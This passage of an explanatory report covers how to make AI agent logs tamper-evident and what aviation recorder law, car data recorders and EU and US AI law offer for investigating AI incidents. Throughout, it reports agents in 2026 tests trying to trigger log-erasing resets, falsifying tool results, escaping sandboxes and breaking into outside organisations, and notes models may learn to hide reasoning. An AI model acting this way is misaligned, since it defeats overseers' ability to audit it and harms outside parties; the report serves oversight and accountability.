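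The proposals for the log itself would have helped the investigators most. With timestamps, they would not have had to estimate when each action happened. Keeping entries through resets would have preserved the activity that resets erased. It would also have removed a temptation for agents to trigger resets, which some tried to do. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any succeeded, but a successful reset could have erased the evidence that it happened. Ordinary append-only storage outside the container would have preserved the entries without any cryptography.

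Chaining and forward security would have helped with the narrower question of whether the transcripts were changed later. If an outside party had held a top value from each day, the investigators could have ruled out such changes.

Remote attestation is the least certain of the three. It usually covers the software that a machine loads when it starts, whereas the agents altered a system that was already running, so a session could have passed the check and fallen under an agent's control an hour later. The proposal is much stronger if the executor runs in a trusted execution environment, where the agent's code never runs, and if the operator repeats the check before releasing each credential. Even then, attestation would not have protected the Hugging Face credentials that agents found in a public dataset.

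These remedies leave out the problem that took the investigators longest to solve, which was whether they had received all the relevant transcripts. For that, OpenAI would have needed to commit to the full set at the time:

1. When a run starts, the recorder adds its identifier, model and task to a list.
2. Every hour, the recorder adds the number of entries in each run so far and a hash of the transcript. The count never goes down, even after a reset.
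3. It computes a top value for the whole list and sends it to an outsider, along with the total number of runs.

Suppose the list shows 52,000 entries for one run, but OpenAI later hands over a transcript with 49,000. The investigators would know that 3,000 entries were missing. If the count was right but someone had altered an entry, the hash would not match. If the recorder hashed each entry separately, OpenAI could still redact private passages, because the hash of a redacted entry would mark its place.

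The count would not have shown which of the tens of thousands of runs had used the message board, and a random sample would have been a weak test. If the investigators had checked 300 of the runs they had not received and found no mention of the board, up to about 1% of those runs could still have used it, or 300 out of 30,000. It would have been better to search every transcript on the list for the board's address, as OpenAI did when it assembled the larger set. The commitment would have let the investigators verify that the search covered every recorded run, but it would not have exposed the falsified tool results or any run that the recorder missed.

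### The operator itself

Internal access controls offer little protection against an operator that wants to change its own records, because the operator appoints the people who administer them. Write-once (WORM) storage at an outside provider does restrain the operator, since even its chief executive can't shorten the retention period under a strict lock. But the operator could still fork its log by keeping a different version in a second account. To prevent that, it has to give an outsider a cryptographic commitment to the log before anyone knows which entries will matter.

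Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, from no anchor to a public blockchain. The table follows their comparison and adds independent witnesses.

| Option | Whom a reader must trust | What the parties must settle beforehand | What survives if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Nothing, since outsiders cannot check the log anyway | Nothing |
| Signed top values | The holder of the signing key | Which key is genuine | Any copies already delivered |
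| Public transparency log | The organisation that runs the log | Which log to use | The log's entries, if others hold copies |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | The timestamps, if others hold copies |
| Independent witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Who the witnesses are | The witnesses' copies of the top value |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running | Which account belongs to the recorder | The published value, but not the entries |

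They conclude that a public blockchain is worth using only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. If two companies already share an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. This seems right, but they support it only by argument. They tested only their own design and left a comparison with the alternatives for later.

Their advice on internal audit is harder to apply, because operators often can't tell in advance which logs will stay internal. OpenAI's ExploitGym transcripts began as records of an internal test and became evidence in an outside investigation within weeks. A chain in OpenAI's own WORM storage would have been good evidence for its managers, but outsiders would still have had to take OpenAI's word that no other version existed, because a witness can't be added after the fact.

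A witness also needs to store little data. An hourly top value with an eight-byte count takes 40 bytes, or about 350 kilobytes a year, and contains no prompts or customer data. The main difficulties are finding an organisation that does not depend on the operator's goodwill and paying someone to respond when a value is late. The counts also reveal how busy the operator's systems are, which some companies would prefer to hide.

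A stronger objection is that a witness can't detect entries that a dishonest operator leaves out. But to leave out the right entries, the operator must know at the time which ones will embarrass it, while editing the log later takes only hindsight. A witness prevents this easier form of falsification, so an operator should have one wherever it may have an interest in what the record shows. In practice, that includes the records of any agent that can harm people outside the company.

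### Two organisations in dispute

When two companies disagree, neither has much reason to trust the other's access controls. Having separate logs helps, because logs that agree are convincing, and OpenAI and Hugging Face matched theirs in July without needing cryptography. But if the logs conflict, a third party has to decide which one to believe.

Cryptography can prevent some of these conflicts. When one company's agent asks another's to do something, the request can carry a signed token that states the limits of the delegated authority, and the receiving company can return a signed receipt. The signatures make it hard for the sender to deny making the request or for the receiver to deny getting it. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a dispute of this kind and found that even a plain log had enough information to resolve it. The anchor's only added benefit was that a neutral party could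 check the record without trusting either side's key or server.

Many disputes would remain even if everyone agreed that the log was genuine. PocketOS and Railway disagreed about whether Railway had made clear what the token could do, and a perfect chain of signed requests would not have settled that.

### How cryptographic protection fails in practice

Keys are a common weak point. In the Agent Flight Recorder, a single master secret generates a key for each batch of entries, and each batch key generates a separate key for every entry. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. If the operator loses the master secret and every key derived from it, nobody can read any of the encrypted entries, though the hashes would still verify. The operator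 should keep a backup of the master secret under the control of two people, away from the log.

If five engineers share a key for signing approvals, a valid signature on a deletion shows that one of them approved it, but not which one. If an AI agent can also use the key, the signature does not even show that a human was involved.

People and programs also fail to check signatures. On 13 July, after some agents on the message board had begun signing their messages, at least one agent acted on a message because it was signed, without verifying the signature. Only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages were signed. An operator should make its software reject any entry or approval whose signature does not verify, because people soon stop checking by hand.

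Heavy use can leave gaps in a log that hashes don't reveal. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that checks an agent's actions and records them in an append-only file. The file recorded every step when the tests ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. The software that read the file skipped damaged lines without warning.

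A program that hashed this file afterwards would have produced a valid chain with almost a third of the records missing. If each program had added its own hashes instead, two of them could have linked to the same earlier entry, and the accident would have looked like tampering. Jing eliminated the losses by making the programs take turns and wait until each record was on disk, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Numbering each event before it reaches the file also helps, because a missing number reveals a lost record.

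Slow checks are another risk because staff are tempted to turn them off. In Jing's system, finding an old record to verify its signature took 676 milliseconds in a file of 50,000 lines. A better search method reduced this to 228 milliseconds, but the program still had to read the whole file to reach the oldest entry. A Merkle tree with an index would avoid that full read.

All these failures can leave an operator too confident in its log. Jing's tests with a single writer, for example, would have supported a claim of complete coverage. Before adding stronger cryptography, an operator should run its recorder at full load and compare the log with the records kept by the services the agents used.

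### Choosing by adversary

An operator that faces several of these adversaries needs the measures from every row that applies.

| Who might falsify the record | Access control to put in place | Cryptography to add | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Separate log account, write-only credential, WORM storage, a copy elsewhere | A chain with its top value held outside the account, if the intruder might reach the logs | Entries written after the intruder takes over the recorder |
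| Employee | Separate administrators for agents and logs, WORM storage, two-person approval for exceptions | A chain that an internal auditor checks, and a personal signing key for each approver | Collusion, and business done on unlogged channels |
| AI agent | A recorder outside the agent's environment, a second log at the receiving service, entries that survive resets | A chain with outside top values, in case the agent gains administrator rights | False results from commands that run only inside the agent's container |
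| Operator | WORM storage that an outside provider controls | Witnesses who receive top values and entry counts from the first day | Entries left out or false from the start, and refusal to hand over the log |
| One of two organisations in dispute | Independent logs on both sides | Signed requests and receipts, with a shared witness, or a public blockchain if the parties cannot agree on one | What the parties understood and had authorised |

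## The legal status of flight recorders and car data recorders

Cryptography cannot force an operator to hand over its log, a problem that aviation handles with law. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and other sounds such as alarms. Their value as evidence depends largely on the rules that determine what they record and who can use the recordings after a crash.

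### From the factory to the laboratory

US rules require airliners to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, so an airline can't avoid creating evidence by leaving a recorder out. The rules also require the flight data recorder on a newly built airliner to record at least 88 kinds of measurement, each at a set rate and accuracy, and to keep the last 25 hours of them. Without these requirements, each manufacturer could decide which facts would be available after an accident.

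A flight recorder's memory also has to survive a crash. The industry standard that US and European regulators use requires it to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at a depth of about 6,000 metres.

eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (49 CFR 830.10) requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records after an accident until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to free someone, to protect it from further damage or to protect the public, and they should sketch or photograph its original position if they can. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB permits otherwise.

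The duty to preserve evidence begins when the accident happens, even if nobody has filed a lawsuit or sent a request. A comparable rule would have let OpenAI wipe the machines that its agents had taken over in July 2026, because doing so protected other people, but would have required the company to copy the disks first if possible.

The NTSB then takes the recorder away. After a Learjet crashed in Florida on 1 November 2026, killing all nine people aboard, investigators recovered the voice recorder and sent it to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, according to Aero Crew News' *NTSB Recovers Cockpit Voice Recorder from Fatal Florida Learjet Crash* (2026). The operator does not choose which minutes to hand over, whereas OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts for its outside investigators. NTSB staff can also be disciplined for releasing a recording's contents prematurely or without authorisation,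 according to the agency's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to join as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. Critics object that a company whose product may be at fault can help interpret the evidence, while the victims' families cannot. The NTSB reduces this risk by keeping custody of the recorder, and it can remove a party that breaks the rules. It removed Tesla in April 2018 after the company published information about a fatal crash still under investigation, though Tesla said that it had withdrawn by choice.

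### Who may hear the recording

US law treats cockpit voice recordings differently from flight data. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1114(c), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may not publish any part of a cockpit voice or video recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. It does this at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it places most of the other factual reports in the public docket. Section 1114(c) does not cover flight data, which anyone can request under the general rule for NTSB records, with exceptions such as trade secrets.

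Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code limits access to cockpit recordings in lawsuits. A judge must first review the recording in private, and can release it to a party only if the transcripts that party already has are not enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The party may use the recording only in that case, and the court must seal it if it becomes evidence.

The same section bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a damages suit over matters the report describes. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the report that contains its finding of probable cause, but let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. The widow could therefore rely on the flight data and wreckage measurements, but would need her own experts to prove the cause.

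Most other countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Paragraph 5.12 protects cockpit recordings, witness statements, private medical information and investigators' opinions. A state may use them only for accident investigation, unless its designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. EU Regulation 996/2010 applies a similar test and extends it to flight data.

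| Rules | Cockpit audio | Flight data |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The NTSB may never publish it, but a judge can release it to a litigant under a protective order | Available on request, with exceptions |
| ICAO Annex 13, paragraph 5.12 | For accident investigation only, unless the designated authority finds that disclosure outweighs the harm | Paragraph 5.12 does not list the raw data, but it does protect investigators' analysis of them |
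| EU Regulation 996/2010 | For the safety investigation only, unless a court or other competent authority finds that the benefits outweigh the harm | For safety investigation, airworthiness and maintenance, unless someone removes identifying details or discloses the data under secure procedures. A court can also order disclosure |

### The bargain with pilots

Pilots work beside a live microphone, and in return the law limits what others can do with the recording. Supporters argue that these limits protect pilots' privacy and keep them candid. If pilots feared that a remark might end their careers, they might say less to each other at moments when talking prevents accidents.

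Pilots' unions raised this fear when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, proposed longer voice recordings. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) counts 37 commenters worried about privacy. One union said that other countries were using recordings to prosecute pilots, contrary to Annex 13. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings for fines or action against a pilot's licence, and that nobody had reported it misusing one.

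That answer leaves out employers, whom many pilots fear most. The FAA concedes that it has no authority over what an owner does with the data once the recorder is returned. The bargain therefore protects pilots less than it first appears to, and they have to rely on union contracts for the remaining protection.

The evidence for the candour argument is also thin. Shortly before Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed in 1988, its crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits to "get it on the recorder" in case they crashed. They talked freely despite knowing they were being recorded, though one crew proves little about others. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the secrecy law to the embarrassment after that audio became public. But the historical notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress added the provision in 1982 and restated it in 1990, so the crash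 could at most have led Congress to revise it.

The main objection is that secrecy keeps evidence from victims and the public. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and the NTSB decides which parts are relevant. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy defends the ban on releasing audio as protecting privacy, the integrity of investigations, and grieving families. Those are good reasons not to broadcast people's last words, but weaker reasons to limit what an injured person can use in court, where a judge can keep the recording sealed. The ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits is meant to stop investigations from turning into trials over money, but it also means that families have to pay experts to establish a cause the government may already have found.

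### From 2 hours to 25

A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, recording new audio over the oldest. The first ones kept 30 minutes, and US rules later required two hours. A major crash usually cuts the aircraft's power, which stops the recorder and preserves the audio leading up to the crash. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder eventually records over the audio of the incident.

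In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials realised how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio, so investigators had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen, decided or said to each other. In 2018 the NTSB recommended recorders that hold 25 hours of audio and listed 14 events since 2003 in which a recorder had overwritten its audio. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

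ICAO and European rules already required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large aircraft built since 2021 when the FAA's final rule took effect on 2 February 2026. The FAA rule covers airliners built since 16 May 2025. Business jets and smaller aircraft that must carry a voice recorder follow in 2027 or 2029, depending on weight. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* states that existing airliners must have the new recorders by 16 May 2030, under a law Congress passed in 2024.

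The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. It estimated the total cost for new aircraft at $69.7 million over 20 years. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that have them would cost roughly $582 million in equipment alone. Longer recording had therefore become cheap well before US rules required it, and the delay made it more expensive to add to aircraft already in service.

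AI incidents are more like the near miss in San Francisco than a crash, because the service usually keeps running and routine deletion can erase the evidence.

### Cockpit audio from a picture

In 2026 the NTSB discovered that it had been publishing cockpit audio in the form of spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is at each moment. UPS flight 2976 had crashed after take-off from Louisville on 4 November 2025, killing 15 people, including all three pilots. Investigators heard an unexplained high-pitched ringing on the voice recording, made spectrograms to study it, and put them in the public docket.

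Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the pictures back into sound. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post the result, but others posted theirs. KION reported that one clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, and that an NTSB spokesperson said "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture".

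The NTSB closed public access to the dockets of all its investigations, saying in its *Docket Status* notice that it was examining the scope of the problem. WNYC reported that by 30 May the agency had restored most of them but was still reviewing 41. McElhone pointed out that the AI had only used existing tools and that a programmer could have done the same by hand, more slowly. By reducing the skill and time needed, AI made an old publishing practice unsafe. Manley, a pilot, thought the crew seemed more professional in the audio than in the transcript because they sounded so calm.

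AI operators could make a similar mistake with hashes. If an operator hides a short log entry but publishes its hash, anyone can work out the entry by hashing likely texts, such as "approved" and "refused", until one matches. The recorder should add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, and the operator should reveal that value only to people allowed to read the entry.

### Recorders in cars

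A car's event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the airbag computer. The US rule on EDRs, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require manufacturers to install one. Any EDR they do install must record specified data, such as speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt, and a tool for reading that data must be on sale. The recorder saves its data when the car's speed changes abruptly or an airbag fires, so it may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian.

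The original US rule for car data recorders required five seconds of data from before the crash, at two measurements per second. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator increased this to 20 seconds at ten measurements per second, with a first compliance date of September 2027. The longer recording is more likely to include the driver's first reaction.

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event data recorder (EDR) the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order to access the data, apart from a few exceptions, which include NTSB investigations, emergency medical care and anonymised research. No independent agency takes custody of the data after an ordinary crash. The Act applies only to data in an EDR as Part 563 defines it, so it probably does not cover the much more detailed files that some cars send to their manufacturers.

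Even federal investigators have had trouble reading those files. Fortune (2018) reported that after a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California, its computers held plenty of information about the crash, but in a format only Tesla could read.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires another kind of recorder. It stores the times at which the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or failed, and when the driver overrode it. The data must be readable after a crash and protected against tampering. Investigators can use it to tell whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software drove as it did, because the recorder does not store camera images.

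### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

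The car's computer had compiled what the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) calls a snapshot, a package of crash data that the car compresses and sends to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe what happened to it:

1. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla moments after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed that it had arrived, and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion.
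2. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could to a thumb drive and said that the data were corrupted.
3. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could have started software updates, which might have overwritten the marked data.
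4. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.
5. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the lawyers, objected that this could destroy the data.
6. In October 2024 he searched a forensic copy of the memory instead. Within minutes he found the deleted data and the confirmation that Tesla had received them.

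Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its engineers, who thought someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

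The snapshot let greentheonly reconstruct what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a person about 116 feet ahead, yet planned a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the video showed that the car had failed to warn McGee, and Tesla said it showed that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

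In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million: $19.5 million in compensatory damages for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million in compensatory damages for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

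Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 business groups supported the appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that large awards deter safer technology. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, which would reduce the total award to about $170 million.

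Bolado's *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (2025) reports that a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over documents about vehicle testing. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* appears to confuse that lawsuit with the one that led to the $243M verdict when it states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla that month for "willful" violations over the missing crash data.

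Nobody can tell how much the missing data influenced the jury. The legal questions were about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, and Tesla calls the data dispute irrelevant. The case is much better evidence of why custody matters. The snapshot survived because the police kept the hardware for five years and nobody overwrote the memory, which was partly luck. An independent investigator can also help a manufacturer, because its findings are more convincing than the same statements from the manufacturer would be. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a driver in a fatal Texas crash had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot.

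### Which features AI records could borrow

| Feature of flight recorders | Could AI records have it? | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory carriage | Yes, for agents that can do serious harm | Someone must decide which agents qualify |
| Prescribed contents and duration | Yes | Agents differ more than airliners do, and a run has no standard length |
| Crash survival | Only by analogy, through storage that the agent and its operator cannot erase | The main danger is deletion, which armour can't prevent |
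| Duty to preserve | Yes | Many AI incidents have no obvious start |
| Independent custody | Partly | The record is spread over many servers and companies |
| Limits on disclosure and use | Partly | One transcript can mix private conversation with technical data |

The duty to preserve records works well in aviation because accidents are easy to recognise. The rules define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage, and the operator usually knows of one within minutes. The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins developed gradually, and no single moment would have triggered such a duty. For AI, lawmakers would have to define triggers that an operator can recognise, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's system or its deletion of live data. Problems that develop gradually need a long default retention period.

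Custody depends even more on physical facts. A flight recorder is a single sealed box, and an investigator can take it away knowing that the airline has no second version. Someone investigating an AI incident receives copies, and needs something like the outside commitments described earlier to confirm that they are complete. The NTSB can also read a recorder in its own laboratory, whereas rerunning a large model requires the developer's weights and expensive hardware, so independent investigators would probably have to do part of their work on the developer's premises.

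The distinction between voice recordings and flight data applies well to AI records. Users' conversations and interviews with engineers deserve protection like that of cockpit audio. Tool calls, permissions and server replies are closer to flight data, so investigators and injured people should be able to get them more easily, once the operator has removed customers' private information.

A model's written reasoning fits neither category neatly. A model has no career to protect, but it can learn to hide reasoning that its developer penalises. A rule similar to the FAA's ban on using cockpit recordings to punish pilots could therefore bar developers from training a model to avoid the suspicious reasoning that its records reveal. The purpose would be to preserve the quality of future evidence, so the rule would not depend on treating the model as a pilot.

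Lawmakers should be more careful about copying the ban on using accident reports as evidence in damages suits. An airline passenger's family can hire their own engineer to interpret the flight data, but a person harmed by an AI agent may be unable to test the model at all. If the investigators' report were also inadmissible, the developer might be the only party in court with evidence about the cause.

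## What the law asks of AI records, and how courts treat them

AI law has nothing as complete as the rules on flight recorders. It more often requires a company to tell a regulator about an incident than to keep the evidence. The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Law | What a company must keep | What it must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Nothing | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
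| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems, for ten years after release | Nothing, unless an authority asks | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Information about serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Those incidents and possible remedies, without undue delay | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No specific records | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, within 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, probably with the other high-risk rules |
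| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly published safety documents, as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

### Logging duties in the EU

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people monitor the system in use and notice when it has become dangerous or changed substantially. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended,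 which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider (the company that develops the system) largely decides which events are relevant. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

Providers and deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use a system) must keep these logs for at least six months, but each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the Act had covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, PocketOS would not have had to keep copies of Cursor's or Railway's logs. Six months is long enough for most of the faults described so far, but the lawyers in the Benavides case recovered Tesla's data more than five years after the crash.

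The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to documentation, such as descriptions of the system's design, training methods and tests. A provider could comply and still delete every rollout and checkpoint.

None of these four duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

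The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the burden on companies. Two draft standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 also covers transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Without a listed standard, each provider has to work out for itself what Article 12 requires.

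### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, it does not need their permission. An airline, by contrast, has to leave wreckage in place until investigators release it, with a few exceptions.

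It is also unclear whether the ban on an "investigation which involves altering the AI system" covers an emergency fix, such as xAI's removal of the instructions that had led Grok to praise Hitler. A cautious provider would copy the weights, prompts, settings and logs, inform the authority, and then make the fix, all of which can take less than an hour. The rule protects only the system, so a provider that left the system alone but let its logs expire after six months would not break it.

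The EU postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but not Article 73, which requires incident reporting. The reporting duty will therefore probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) states that Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Article 55 does not prohibit providers from altering the model. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines and requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years.

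### State laws and voluntary audits in the United States

California's SB 53 is mainly a reporting law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law's only retention rule is that a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the redacted text for five years.

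New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to keep test records for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The governor then negotiated amendments that made the act much less useful to investigators by bringing it close to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

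The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and relies on auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can examine only what a company has kept, so the commitment will help incident investigators if those standards require companies to keep records.

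### Whether these laws covered the July 2026 tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and neither the EU nor California wrote its law mainly for such tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

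That is probably the right result, but the law is less clear than KQED suggests. SB 53's critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on one specified program, not the false tool results that agents put into their transcripts. OpenAI could reply that those falsifications were small and obvious and did not point to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

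In the EU, the dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers tests like these. The Act's scope supports their view, because the Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the research model behind about 95% of the agents was not on any market.

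The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, so an exemption for work before release fits them badly. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. The mention of development would mean much less if the duty began only at release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a related argument from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

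The Commission's case therefore looks much stronger for Sol than for the research model. It is also stronger on risk assessment than on incident reporting. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of four private code repositories may not meet that definition.

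A sensible rule would exempt internal tests from reporting until an agent accesses an outside system without permission, then require the developer to preserve the full record and report the incident. Developers test models by provoking dangerous behaviour, and a duty to report each instance would overwhelm regulators and might discourage the tests. These reasons for an exemption weaken once an agent reaches someone else's computer, because the owner has not agreed to the test and cannot see the developer's records.

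### The official inquiries after July

Both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had entered three outside organisations during testing, voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin reports that the office found them insufficient and in October 2026 sent formal requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

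US states acted sooner, using consumer protection laws that do not mention AI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August telling it to preserve all materials relating "in any way" to the intrusion, including the use of other accounts or services. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the office made sixteen requests, six of them copied almost word for word from the letter, and asked for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns. OpenAI promised the authorities a technical report and asked California to strengthen a safety law.

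California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

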